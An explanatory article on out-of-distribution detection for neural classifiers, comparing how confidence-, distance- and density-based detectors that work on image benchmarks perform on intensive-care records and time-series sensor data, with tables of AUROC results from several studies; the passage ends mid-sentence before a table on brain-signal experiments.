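# Why out-of-distribution detectors that succeed on image benchmarks can fail on tabular and sensor data

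## What do out-of-distribution detectors measure, and how are they tested on images?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising when a machine-learning model in use receives an input unlike its training data. Classifiers need this check because they assign every input to one of the classes they know, often with high confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, which gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. Alongside each prediction, an OOD detector gives a score for how unfamiliar the input is, so that a system can withhold the prediction or pass the case to a person.

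Researchers developed most of today's detectors on photographs, and some of these detectors fail badly on other kinds of data. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023), in *Unmasking the Chameleons*, trained a plain neural network to predict which intensive-care patients in a database called MIMIC-IV would die in hospital. They then gave it patients from eICU, a database that covers a wider range of hospitals. A detector should score the eICU patients as less familiar. In random pairs of one patient from each database, a standard detector did so about 13% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. On CIFAR-10, a widely used set of small photographs, the same detector orders about 90% of pairs correctly.

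### Scores, thresholds and error rates

In-distribution (ID) data come from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a different one. How different it must be is partly a matter of convention. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which describes the standard image benchmark, proposes a strict definition in which some region must hold nearly all of the OOD distribution's probability and almost none of the ID distribution's. Photographs of cars meet this definition for a classifier trained on animals. For a model trained on one hospital's patients, those of a second hospital mostly would not, because many of them resemble patients of the first.

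In the standard image tests, OOD data must also belong to a new class. A blurred photograph of a dog still counts as ID because "dog" is among the classifier's answers. By that rule, patients from another hospital would also be ID for a model that predicts whether patients die or survive. Azizmalayeri and colleagues use "OOD" for any change of distribution, and it has that broader meaning here, so another hospital, a new class or a faulty sensor can all produce OOD data. Near-OOD data overlap heavily with the ID data, while far-OOD data are clearly separate from them.

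A detector gives each input x an OOD score S(x) and flags the input as OOD if S(x) ≥ λ, where λ is a threshold the user picks. For all scores below, higher means more likely OOD. Many papers do the opposite and give familiar inputs high scores. Reversing the sign of the score doesn't change how well the detector separates familiar inputs from OOD ones.

The usual measure of quality needs no threshold. It is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", and it equals the chance that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input, with ties counting half:

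AUROC = Pr(S_OOD > S_ID) + ½ Pr(S_OOD = S_ID)

Suppose three ID inputs score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and two OOD inputs score 0.3 and 0.6. Pairing each OOD input with each ID input gives six pairs. The OOD input scores higher in every pair except 0.3 and 0.4, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%.

Guessing gives 50%. A value below 50% means that the ranking is reversed, so unfamiliar inputs tend to get the scores meant for familiar ones. Such a detector still carries information, since multiplying its scores by −1 would turn 13% into 87%. But nobody can know to change the sign without OOD examples, and the new sign may be wrong for the next kind of OOD input.

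A second measure, FPR95, is the error rate at a single threshold. OpenOOD sets the threshold to catch 95% of the OOD inputs and reports the share of ID inputs that the detector flags by mistake. In the example above, catching both OOD inputs requires a threshold of 0.3, which also flags the ID input at 0.4, so the error rate is one in three. Some papers instead set the threshold to accept 95% of the ID inputs and report the share of OOD inputs that the detector also accepts.

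A detector can have a good AUROC and still have a poor FPR95. In *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wang and Xiao (2026) measured both for the simplest detector on CIFAR-10 and its near-OOD images. The AUROC was 88.0%, but catching 95% of the OOD images meant rejecting 48.2% of the ordinary ones. If 10 of 1,000 inputs were OOD, the detector would catch nine or ten of them at that threshold and raise about 480 false alarms.

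### From activations to a score

A neural classifier passes its input through a stack of layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit computes a number, its activation, from the numbers in the layer before. Detectors mostly read the penultimate layer, the last one before the outputs. From its activations a, the final layer computes one raw output per class, the logit, as a weighted sum plus a constant: z = Wa + b. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

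pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

For three classes with logits of 4, 1 and 0, softmax gives probabilities of about 94%, 5% and 2%. The exponential function grows fast, so modest differences between logits become large differences between probabilities. Hendrycks and Gimpel say this is why softmax rarely spreads probability evenly over the classes, even for an input that belongs to none of them.

Their own detector, maximum softmax probability (MSP), nonetheless uses the largest of these probabilities. It rests on a comparison: OOD inputs may get high probabilities, but on average lower ones than ID inputs get. As an OOD score,

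S_MSP(x) = −maxₖ pₖ

The main alternative is the energy score, which skips the softmax and works on the logits:

S_energy(x) = −log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

For the logits 4, 1 and 0, the energy is about −4.07. Adding 10 to each logit lowers the energy to −14.07 but leaves the probabilities unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Energy therefore reflects the overall level of the logits, which MSP discards. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) illustrates the benefit with two images, one from CIFAR-10 and one from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Their maximum probabilities are 1.0 and 0.99, but their energies are −11.19 and −7.11. Energy has this advantage only if OOD inputs produce smaller logits.

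MSP and energy are confidence-based detectors, which use only the classifier's outputs. Activation-shaping detectors such as ReAct, ASH and SCALE clip, remove or rescale penultimate activations, recompute the logits and then calculate a confidence score, usually energy. Most activation-shaping detectors have a cut-off, and Guglielmo and Masana (2026) point out in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* that choosing it typically relies on a set of known outliers.

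Distance-based detectors score a new input by how far its activations are from those of the training data, usually using Mahalanobis distance or k-nearest neighbours (kNN). Like confidence-based and activation-shaping methods, they are post-hoc, meaning they can be added to a trained classifier without retraining it. These categories overlap, since some methods combine a distance with the logits.

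Density-based detectors use a separate model of the ID inputs instead of the classifier, and they flag inputs that the model assigns low probability or reconstructs badly. An autoencoder, for instance, compresses an input into a short code and rebuilds it from that code; a large reconstruction error is treated as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with showing that a model of the inputs is not strictly necessary, since a classifier's own probabilities can be used to detect OOD inputs. Density models still remained in use for medical tables, and Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested seven of them alongside 17 post-hoc detectors.

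### The image protocol

Testing a detector requires OOD data. According to the survey, earlier work on deep classifiers often relied on poor or proprietary test data. Hendrycks and Gimpel instead used existing public datasets, treating one as OOD for a classifier trained on another. Their CIFAR-10 classifier with MSP reached an AUROC of 95% against photographs of scenes and 97% against random noise. Their results on language varied more. A model that labels parts of speech in newspaper text separated newspaper words from words in tweets with an AUROC of 80%, but the AUROC was only 61% for weblogs, whose style is closer to a newspaper's.

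OpenOOD standardized this practice. For its CIFAR-10 test, Zhang and colleagues train a ResNet-18, a mid-sized image network, on 50,000 photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. The ID test set is another 9,000 photographs. The near-OOD images come from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also show single objects, but of other kinds. The far-OOD images are handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. OpenOOD excludes 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from the scene collection because their content overlaps with CIFAR's. It also reserves 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images, from 20 categories that do not occur in the test, for tuning the detectors' settings.

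The large version starts from ImageNet-1K, which has 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes, and usually a pretrained ResNet-50. With so many classes, it is hard to tell by meaning alone which OOD datasets are near and which are far. Zhang and colleagues therefore sorted the datasets by how difficult they were for existing detectors, so "near" on ImageNet partly means "hard to detect".

Wang and Xiao reran many post-hoc detectors on these splits in November 2026. The table gives their AUROC results in percent, except for the Mahalanobis row and the ImageNet results for kNN, which come from Zhang and colleagues, who used the same benchmark.

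| Detector | Family | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | confidence | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Energy | confidence | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| ReAct | activation-shaping | 87.1 | 90.4 | 77.4 | 93.7 |
| ASH | activation-shaping | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |
| SCALE | activation-shaping | 82.6 | 86.4 | 81.4 | 96.5 |
| kNN | distance | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
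| Mahalanobis | distance | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |

On images, a good post-hoc detector scores about 90% on CIFAR-10 and above 95% on far-OOD images for ImageNet. Near-OOD images for ImageNet are still hard. SCALE has the highest score in the table for these, 81.4%, but it rejects about 60% of ordinary images in order to catch 95% of the OOD ones. Detectors that see outlier images during training are not post-hoc, but they can do better. *AOE* (2026) reports 95.6% on near-OOD and 97.0% on far-OOD images for one such method on CIFAR-10.

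No method performs best everywhere, as Zhang and colleagues stress. SCALE beats MSP by 11 points on far-OOD images for ImageNet but loses to it by four on CIFAR-10. The choice of network matters at least as much. In *AdaSCALE*, Regmi (2026) ran SCALE on eight ImageNet classifiers, with slightly different OOD sets. Its far-OOD AUROC was 95.4% on a ResNet-50 and 66.8% on Swin-B, a transformer network. Results on images are therefore less uniform than the best figures suggest, although on ResNets even the weak entries in the table stay above 50%. The table has no density-based row. OpenOOD's main results cover classifiers with post-hoc scores and classifiers with modified training, but not plain autoencoders.

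### What changes with tables and sensor streams

A CIFAR-10 image is a grid of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each. All 3,072 numbers have the same unit and the same fixed range. The picture depends on how the pixels are arranged. Neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, and image networks exploit this regularity.

Unlike the pixels of an image, the columns of a table (its input variables) can be reordered without any loss of meaning. One table may contain age in years, blood pressure, a laboratory value and a category such as the type of admission. Each numerical variable has its own unit and spread, and often no firm upper limit. Sensor readings are ordered in time, but their channels can differ just as much. A machine may report temperature, pressure and vibration together, on unrelated scales.

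Tables also have missing values, because hospitals do not record every variable for every patient. Azizmalayeri and colleagues chose variables that most patients have and dropped the patients who still lacked a value. To fit repeated measurements into a table, they computed six statistics for each variable (among them the mean, the minimum and the number of measurements) over seven windows of the patient's stay. Each series of measurements therefore becomes 42 columns, and a single odd reading can change many of them.

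The number of classes also differs. ImageNet has 1,000, while the hospital task has two, death and survival. With two classes, MSP depends only on the difference between the two logits and can never fall below 50%. The training sets are often, but not always, smaller than those for images. MIMIC-IV yielded 18,180 patients after filtering, of whom about 2,300 died, whereas CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class. But the eICU set, with 54,826 patients, is larger than CIFAR-10's entire training set.

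Finally, OOD test data is harder to find for tabular models than for image models. A CIFAR-10 classifier can process any photograph once it is resized, but a model trained on hospital data can process only rows with the same columns. To compare MIMIC-IV with eICU, Azizmalayeri and colleagues had to restrict both databases to their shared variables. For near-OOD tests, they split a single database, for example with patients older than 70 as the ID data and everyone else as OOD.

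## How do they perform on intensive-care records?

The reversed scores on MIMIC-IV had a precedent in *Trust Issues* (Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà, 2020), which tested whether a neural network's uncertainty can reveal unfamiliar intensive-care patients. For most methods it could not, and the networks often became more certain of their predictions after one value in a record was corrupted.

### The 2020 tests

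The task is to predict from the first 48 hours of an intensive-care stay whether the patient will die in hospital. Later studies used the same task. Ulmer and colleagues used eICU and MIMIC-III, an earlier version of MIMIC-IV with records from one Boston hospital. They included adults who stayed at least 48 hours and dropped some irregular cases, which left 21,139 stays in MIMIC-III and 38,072 in eICU, with a death rate of about 13% in both. Both databases contain the same 14 measurements, such as heart rate, blood glucose and level of consciousness. At 42 columns per measurement, as in the later benchmark, that makes 588 input variables. Ulmer and colleagues standardised each variable by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, and filled gaps with the mean.

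Several of their methods make more than one prediction per patient and look for disagreement. An ensemble consists of several networks trained separately. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network repeatedly and switches off random units each time. Bayes-by-Backprop learns a distribution for every weight instead of a single value, and draws new weights for each prediction. One measure of disagreement among K predictions is their mutual information:

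I = H(p̄) − (1/K) Σₖ H(pₖ)

Here pₖ is the probability of death in prediction k and p̄ is the average of these probabilities. H is the entropy, which is one bit for a probability of 50% and zero for 0% or 100%. If two networks both give 50%, I is zero because their predictions are the same, even though the outcome is uncertain. If one gives 90% and the other 10%, the average is still 50%, but I is about 0.53 bits.

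For comparison, the study included single networks with MSP and entropy, logistic regression, and two density-based detectors: an autoencoder and probabilistic principal component analysis (PPCA). PPCA models the data by the few directions in which they vary most and gives a low probability to rows that fit this pattern badly.

To imitate faulty equipment or a typing error, Ulmer and colleagues multiplied one input variable by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 throughout the test set. They did this for 100 randomly chosen variables and averaged the results. For most models, AUROC fell as the factor grew, ending far below 50%, although it should have risen because the records were becoming more abnormal. The exceptions were the autoencoder, PPCA and two of the methods based on disagreement, Bayes-by-Backprop and the anchored ensemble.

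In an anchored ensemble, a penalty during training pulls each network's weights toward its own random anchor point. Ulmer and colleagues suspect that this makes the networks more diverse, so their predictions differ more on unusual inputs. On MIMIC-III, the anchored ensemble predicted deaths almost as well as an ordinary ensemble, with an AUROC of 83.7% against 84.7%. Bayes-by-Backprop reached only 62.8%. Its predictions probably varied because it had never learned the task properly, so it is hard to use despite its success as a detector.

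Held-out patient groups were harder to detect than corrupted values. The researchers left one group at a time out of training (such as women, Black patients, elective admissions or people with epilepsy) and then treated it as OOD. The methods could detect only newborns in MIMIC-III. The autoencoder and PPCA also failed on the other groups, although less badly than the classifiers.

Newborns' averages differed significantly from the training patients' on 70% of the variables, the highest share in MIMIC-III. But every method missed the elective admissions in eICU, even though their averages differed on 81% of the variables. With thousands of patients, even a small shift in an average is statistically significant. In a two-dimensional plot, the elective patients lie scattered among the rest.

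Whole databases should be easier to tell apart, since MIMIC-III and eICU hardly overlap in a similar plot. The autoencoder and PPCA separated them best, whichever database they were trained on. The anchored ensemble and Bayes-by-Backprop also did comparatively well when trained on MIMIC-III, but not when trained on eICU, so Ulmer and colleagues attribute those two methods' success to peculiarities of the training data.

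### Twenty-four detectors on three networks

Azizmalayeri and colleagues greatly widened the comparison in a benchmark that Cinà also co-wrote. They used MIMIC-IV instead of MIMIC-III and ran all 17 post-hoc detectors on three kinds of network. They published the study in the *International Journal of Medical Informatics* in 2025, but the figures here come from the 2023 preprint.

The multilayer perceptron (MLP) is the plain network from the opening example, in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer. The ResNet is an MLP with normalisation and shortcuts between layers. Unlike the image networks of the same name, it does not use the arrangement of pixels. The FT-Transformer represents each input variable separately and combines them through attention, which recalculates the weight of each element for every input. It predicted deaths best, with an AUROC of 80.1% on MIMIC-IV, compared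 with 77.3% for the ResNet and 75.6% for the MLP.

The table shows how well eight of the post-hoc detectors separated the two databases. Each entry gives the average AUROC over five runs, in percent, and the spread between runs.

| Detector | MIMIC-IV as ID, MLP | MIMIC-IV as ID, ResNet | MIMIC-IV as ID, FT-Transformer | eICU as ID, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 13.4 ± 7.7 | 19.5 ± 10.3 | 66.1 ± 7.6 | 51.2 ± 1.2 |
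| Energy | 14.4 ± 7.7 | 38.5 ± 27.0 | 64.4 ± 5.9 | 51.4 ± 1.4 |
| GradNorm | 12.7 ± 7.9 | 7.5 ± 4.8 | 66.4 ± 6.8 | 50.2 ± 1.3 |
| ASH | 14.0 ± 7.3 | 40.5 ± 27.9 | 58.0 ± 8.5 | 50.6 ± 1.3 |
| ReAct | 74.3 ± 19.6 | 81.4 ± 9.1 | 64.0 ± 4.3 | 52.5 ± 1.2 |
| kNN | 65.4 ± 8.3 | 93.0 ± 1.9 | 92.0 ± 0.6 | 79.4 ± 1.2 |
| ViM | 97.8 ± 2.4 | 99.5 ± 0.2 | 96.8 ± 0.7 | 69.9 ± 1.4 |
| Mahalanobis | 98.9 ± 0.6 | 99.7 ± 0.1 | 94.2 ± 0.7 | 84.3 ± 1.4 |

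On the MLP trained on MIMIC-IV, nine of the 17 detectors score below 17% and the other eight score above 62%. The low-scoring group contains the detectors that use the logits more or less directly, along with GradNorm, which measures the size of gradients backpropagated through the network.

These nine results are not fully independent. Temperature scaling divides both logits by the same constant before the softmax. With two classes, that changes the probabilities but not the ranking of inputs, so its 13.3% and MSP's 13.4% are effectively one result. Energy and the maximum logit also use the same two logits, and they score 14.4% and 14.2%.

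Mahalanobis distance and ViM, which combines the logits with a measure of how unusual the activations are, separate eICU patients almost perfectly on the same network. The penultimate layer therefore contains the information needed to recognise these patients, but the confidence scores lose or reverse it. kNN gives weaker support for this, because it also measures distance in that layer but reached only 65.4% on the MLP, against 93.0% on the ResNet.

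ReAct does not fit the division between confidence and distance. Its cap on large activations lifted the average from about 14% to 74.3%, but the benefit depended heavily on the training run, with a spread of 19.6 points. ASH, another activation-shaping detector, did no better than plain energy. A later paper by the same researchers, *Mitigating Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations* (2024), bases a correction on unusually large activations.

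Among the density-based detectors, the autoencoder and PPCA both scored 99.8% with MIMIC-IV as ID, and 96.5% and 96.7% respectively with eICU as ID. HI-VAE scored only 68.8% and 56.7% on the same two tests, even though it is a type of autoencoder designed for tables that mix numbers and categories. A normalising flow, which learns to transform the training data into a bell-shaped distribution, had a perfect score with eICU as ID but scored 87.4% with MIMIC-IV as ID.

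The benchmark shows that some post-hoc detectors work well on intensive-care records, although the 2020 results had suggested that none were suitable. Mahalanobis distance on the ResNet and PPCA both average about 98% over the two directions.

However, detectors with high AUROCs can still raise many false alarms. With eICU as the in-distribution dataset, the autoencoder also flagged 17.5% of eICU patients when set to catch 95% of MIMIC-IV patients. Mahalanobis distance on the MLP, which had an AUROC of 84.3%, flagged 62.7% of eICU patients at the same detection rate.

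The FT-Transformer removed the reversed rankings between databases. None of its 17 detectors fell below 50% in either direction, and MSP reached 66.1% with MIMIC-IV as ID and 74.3% with eICU. Azizmalayeri and colleagues suggest that attention helps because it lets the network account for relations between input variables, but they did not isolate its effect, for instance by removing attention from an otherwise identical network.

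On a toy problem with two input variables, the MLP and the ResNet became more confident with distance from the training data. The transformer became more confident in some directions and less in others, so it reduces overconfidence but doesn't eliminate it. An AUROC of 66% is also modest, given that an autoencoder separates the same two databases almost perfectly. The ResNet gave the best post-hoc detection even though the transformer predicted deaths better, so accuracy on the medical task is a poor guide to which network will support good detection.

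### One wrong value

Azizmalayeri and colleagues also repeated the corruption test, with factors up to 1,000. It has an advantage over comparisons between hospitals, because the researchers know exactly what is wrong with the record. These are the average AUROCs in percent for eICU:

| Detector | × 10 | × 100 | × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP on the MLP | 40.5 | 27.1 | 14.2 |
| ReAct on the MLP | 45.0 | 37.3 | 31.3 |
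| ViM on the MLP | 48.5 | 47.2 | 46.0 |
| Mahalanobis on the MLP | 68.5 | 82.8 | 89.2 |
| MSP on the FT-Transformer | 50.9 | 55.8 | 71.3 |
| HI-VAE | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.1 |
| Autoencoder | 80.5 | 88.4 | 90.0 |

MSP and Mahalanobis distance are computed from the same network, but as the error grows, MSP makes the input look more normal while Mahalanobis distance makes it look more anomalous. This happens because the MLP becomes more confident even as its activations move further from those of the training data. Ulmer and Cinà had already proved in 2021 that networks of this kind can behave this way.

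ViM on the MLP is an exception among the detectors that take account of distance, since it stays slightly below chance however large the error. On the ResNet it rises from 72.2% to 91.5%. ReAct also depends on the network. It gets worse with larger errors on the MLP but reaches 74.8% on the ResNet for a factor of 1,000. ReAct's success in separating the databases therefore does not carry over to a plain data error. HI-VAE does not respond to the errors at all.

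A factor of ten is the most realistic case, since a misplaced decimal point produces it. At that factor, Mahalanobis distance on the MLP orders only 68.5% of pairs correctly. The best result for eICU, 84.4%, comes from the local outlier factor, which compares the density of records around a patient with the density around that patient's nearest neighbours. MSP on the FT-Transformer becomes useful only at much larger errors, and on MIMIC-IV it is still at chance (49.6%) for a factor of 100.

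Even the best detectors level off at around 90%, probably in part because of the test itself. Multiplying a zero by any factor leaves it unchanged, so some of the "corrupted" records are identical to the originals.

### Groups within one database

When the OOD patients come from the same database as the ID patients, most of the differences between detectors disappear. With patients over 70 as ID and younger ones as OOD, every detector on every network scored between 44% and 52% on eICU and between 47% and 57% on MIMIC-IV. Splits by sex gave similar results. Some of these groups may be too alike for any detector to separate, in which case the scores are of little use for judging the detectors.

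One split of MIMIC-IV was easier. The ID patients were those who first entered the cardiovascular intensive-care unit, and the OOD patients started in other units. A variational autoencoder, which encodes each input as a distribution instead of a single code, scored 79.7%, and MSP on the FT-Transformer scored 77.6%. On the MLP, relative Mahalanobis distance, a variant designed for near-OOD data, scored 60.9%, below the original version's 68.0%. The normalising flow scored 31.8%, so density-based detectors can also reverse the ranking.

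MSP on the MLP scored 66.0% on this split, almost as much as Mahalanobis distance. With the same type of network, MSP scored 13.4% in the comparison between databases. It therefore works moderately well for patients from another ward of the same hospital but fails for patients from other hospitals, who are much easier to recognise by other means. The worst failures on these records occur when OOD patients differ greatly from the training data, whereas on CIFAR-10 MSP does slightly better on far-OOD images than on near-OOD ones.

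### Why the two databases give different results

When the MLP is trained on MIMIC-IV, confidence-based detectors rank patients in reverse, rating those from eICU as more familiar than those from MIMIC-IV. The same detectors perform close to chance when the training database is eICU. Azizmalayeri and colleagues attribute the difference to the diversity of eICU, which covers many hospitals. Training on a wider range of patients may make the network less overconfident about those from MIMIC-IV.

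Other results in the benchmark fit this idea. Mahalanobis distance on the MLP improves instead, from 84.3% with eICU as ID to 98.9% with MIMIC-IV as ID, and the autoencoder improves from 96.5% to 99.8%. This would be expected if eICU patients lie further from the MIMIC-IV training data than MIMIC-IV patients lie from the eICU training data. The extra distance would make these patients easier for distance-based detectors to identify, but it would also make an overconfident network more confident.

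This explanation does not extend to the corruption test. With a factor of 1,000, MSP on the MLP scored 14.2% on eICU and 21.8% on MIMIC-IV, so the greater diversity of eICU did not help, as Azizmalayeri and colleagues point out. Training on data from many hospitals may cover the ordinary range of patients more fully, but it does not make a network more reliable on values far outside that range.

The benchmark also has no experiment that changes diversity alone. The eICU set is three times as large as the MIMIC-IV set, its death rate is 6.8% instead of 12.6%, and the MLP predicts deaths much better on it, with an AUROC of 85.7% against 75.6%. Any of these differences could affect confidence. Training on eICU subsets of equal size, some from one hospital and some from many, would test the effect of diversity more directly.

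It is also unclear exactly what distinguishes the databases. After the restriction to shared variables, the records consist of age, sex and statistics on nine measurements, including the number of times staff took each one. A detector could therefore detect the routines of a hospital or its record system without detecting anything unusual about the patient.

### Evidence from other groups

Most of this evidence comes from one group of researchers in Amsterdam. Cinà co-authored the 2020 tests, the benchmark, the extreme-activation correction and *OOD Detection for Medical Applications* (2021), which gives guidelines for testing detectors on medical tables. The two large comparisons share the prediction task, the eICU database and the method of turning measurements into columns, so a weakness in that method would affect both. The code for both is public, which makes it easier for outsiders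 to check the results.

Work by other groups supports the broader concern. *BEDS-Bench* (2021), an earlier benchmark of models for health records, describes high confidence in wrong predictions as a common problem with OOD patients. In *Looking for Out-of-Distribution Environments in Multi-center Critical Care Data* (2022), Spathis and Hyland asked which hospitals should count as OOD. According to Azizmalayeri and colleagues, Spathis and Hyland found that access to OOD data did not improve performance on intensive-care patients.

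More recent studies have tested other methods on the same kind of records. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) trained networks on 40,406 stays from MIMIC-III and used 5,357 newborn admissions as OOD data, with mutual information as the score. This test is easy because newborns were the one group that the 2020 methods could detect, and age, one of the 44 input variables, is nearly enough by itself to distinguish them from the training patients. The data preparation, which follows an earlier paper by Cinà and others, also removes extreme values, which misled the networks in the corruption tests.

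*Towards Trustworthy AI in Healthcare*, from January 2025, compares two methods of estimating uncertainty, also on MIMIC-III. The paper sets the threshold so that 90% of ordinary inputs fall below it for toy data, but only 70% for the hospital records, so about three in ten ordinary records trigger an alarm.

*ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, another study from 2025, measures how unusual each patient was by the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, trained separately for each hospital dataset, instead of the classifier's confidence. None of these three studies repeats the comparison between confidence-based and distance-based detectors, so they do not check the reversed MSP scores.

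### Do unfamiliar patients get worse predictions?

Missing an OOD patient matters most when the prediction is also wrong, which isn't always the case. In the 2020 tests, ordinary networks trained on one database ranked patients in the other by risk of death with an AUROC of 87%, slightly higher than on the database they were trained on, even though the two sets of records barely overlapped in the plot. *General OOD detection via model-aware and subspace-aware variable priority* describes one reason why OOD detections and wrong predictions can fail to coincide. A detector that looks only at the input variables cannot determine whether an unusual one matters for the prediction.

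Results were worse for emergency admissions in MIMIC-III. Networks trained without these patients predicted their deaths with an AUROC of 71% to 75%, and the uncertainty scores gave almost no warning. Ulmer and colleagues consider this combination dangerous because doctors might treat several such patients before anyone noticed the drop in performance. But emergency patients make up 87% of the database, so excluding them also removed most of the training data. Unfamiliarity is therefore not the only possible cause of the poor predictions.

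In the University of Amsterdam doctoral thesis *Out-of-distribution detection for reliable medical AI* (July 2026), Azizmalayeri reported worse predictions for OOD patients in two further applications, predicting falls and comparing intensive-care units. Errors in predicting falls could misdirect prevention. Comparisons of intensive-care units set the deaths in each unit against the number a model predicts, so if the model is wrong about unusual patients, a unit that treats many of them can appear better or worse than it is.

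A chapter of the thesis covers patients who received a new aortic valve through a catheter. The preprint version, *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues, 2026), uses the records of 10,693 patients from five Dutch hospitals, of whom 3.3% died within 30 days. The researchers trained a logistic regression on four hospitals, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this for each hospital. An autoencoder measured how unusual each patient was. Patients counted as OOD if their score exceeded that of 90% of the training hospitals' patients.

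Predictions were markedly worse for the OOD patients in all five hospitals. The main measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival). Where deaths are rare, this score tends to rise with the death rate, so a sicker group can get a worse score even when the model is sound. AUROC does not have this weakness, and it also differed between the groups.

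At one hospital, the error rose slowly as patients differed more from the training data, then jumped for the most unusual tenth. Azizmalayeri and colleagues conclude that the model would remain usable at the four hospitals it came from if a detector withheld predictions for such patients. At another hospital, the predictions stayed worse even after the researchers reweighted the patients to resemble the training data. Fewer patients died there, 2.7% compared with 3.4% at the other four, and the reweighting barely changed that. Similar patients may have had a better chance of survival at that hospital, a difference that a detector cannot identify from the input variables.

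## How do they perform on time series and sensor data?

The intensive-care benchmarks turned each series of measurements into summary statistics. Many other systems classify the signal itself, such as the output of a motion sensor worn on the hip or electrodes on the scalp. On these signals, confidence-based detectors often score close to chance, and on one set of movement data they reverse the ranking almost as badly as on MIMIC-IV. Distance-based detectors usually do better, though they sometimes reverse the ranking too.

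### Thirteen datasets with half the classes held out

In *TS-OOD*, Gungor, Rios and colleagues (2025) compared detectors on 13 datasets from a public time-series archive. The datasets include gestures, handwriting, brain signals and road traffic, and their recordings have between 2 and 963 channels and between 8 and 1,751 time steps. In each dataset, they treated half of the classes as ID and the other half as OOD. They trained the classifier only on the ID classes and used a test set with equal numbers of ID and OOD samples.

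All recordings in a test therefore come from the same source, so a detector can't succeed just by detecting a different type of sensor. Earlier time series studies often took their OOD data from an unrelated dataset, which Gungor and colleagues consider a much easier test.

They trained a ResNet that looks for patterns along the time axis, a transformer, and an LSTM, which processes a series step by step and keeps a running memory. They ran eight established detectors on these networks. Five of them, MSP, energy, GradNorm, ReAct and Mahalanobis distance, also appeared in the hospital benchmark. The others were ODIN, which rescales the logits and slightly alters the input before computing MSP; DICE, another method from image research; and deep feature modelling.

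Most of the detectors, including ReAct and DICE, gave unreliable results. Detection was slightly better on the ResNet than on the transformer, and far worse on the LSTM than on either. Deep feature modelling did best on all three networks.

This method applies principal component analysis (PCA), the technique behind PPCA, to the activations of each ID class. It describes a new input's activations a using only the directions in which that class varies most, and measures what is left over:

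e_c(a) = ‖(a − μ_c) − U_c U_cᵀ(a − μ_c)‖²

Here μ_c is the average activation vector of class c, and the columns of U_c are its main directions. Suppose a layer has two units, and the activations of a class lie along the diagonal through (2, 2). An input at (3, 1) is off the diagonal and gets an error of 2. An input at (5, 5) is on the diagonal, so it gets an error of zero, however far it is from the training examples. Mahalanobis distance would also count distance along the diagonal.

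Gungor and colleagues also replaced PCA with two other models of the activations. One was a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary around the training data. It performed nearly as consistently as the PCA version, so the advantage doesn't seem to depend on PCA.

Detection performance also depended on how the network was trained. In contrastive training, a network learns to give matching recordings similar activations and other recordings different ones. This requires altered copies of the training data, known as augmentations. On Libras, a set of hand movements from Brazilian sign language, the average AUROC across detectors was 76% when the copies were multiplied by a smooth random curve (magnitude warping) but 61% when they contained added noise. None of the augmentations was best on every dataset, and even magnitude warping, which had the highest average, reached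 only 63.4%.

Contrastive training with magnitude warping improved the average AUROC by 4.3% over ordinary training. ReAct and DICE gained the most, while MSP and ODIN barely changed. Gungor and colleagues chose this augmentation because it had given the best detection results, so the gain may be somewhat inflated.

### Small datasets and weak classifiers

These results don't show that time series are harder than images, because the study has no matching image experiment. Ten of its 13 training sets contain 120 to 275 recordings, even before half the classes are removed. The handwriting dataset has about six training examples per class, far fewer than CIFAR-10. An image classifier trained on six photographs per class might also be a poor basis for OOD detection.

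The classifiers were fairly weak, with an average accuracy of 73.7% on the ID classes after ordinary training. Detection tended to be better where accuracy was higher, with a correlation of 0.885 for deep feature modelling, 0.710 for energy, 0.690 for Mahalanobis distance, 0.491 for MSP and 0.400 for ReAct.

Gungor and colleagues take the higher correlations as a sign that distance and density methods may suit time series better. But a correlation shows only that accuracy and detection rise together, so a detector could have a high correlation and still perform poorly. If each dataset contributes one point, a correlation of 0.400 could also easily arise by chance. The correlations are not very stable either, falling to 0.703 for deep feature modelling and rising to 0.520 for ReAct under contrastive training.

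Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Time-Series Domain*, had already blamed such failures on weak classifiers. They argue that real time-series datasets are usually small and unbalanced, which makes the networks trained on them inaccurate and detection poor. In their tests on six datasets, ODIN averaged between 50% and 71%.

An experiment on brain signals only partly supports this explanation. In *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs*, Mulder, Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues (2026) studied systems that let people control a device by imagining or making movements. The systems record brain activity with electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG). For each person, the researchers trained a classifier on three of four classes, such as left hand, right hand and feet, and used the fourth as OOD data. The table shows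 average AUROCs for classification and median AUROCs for detection, in percent.

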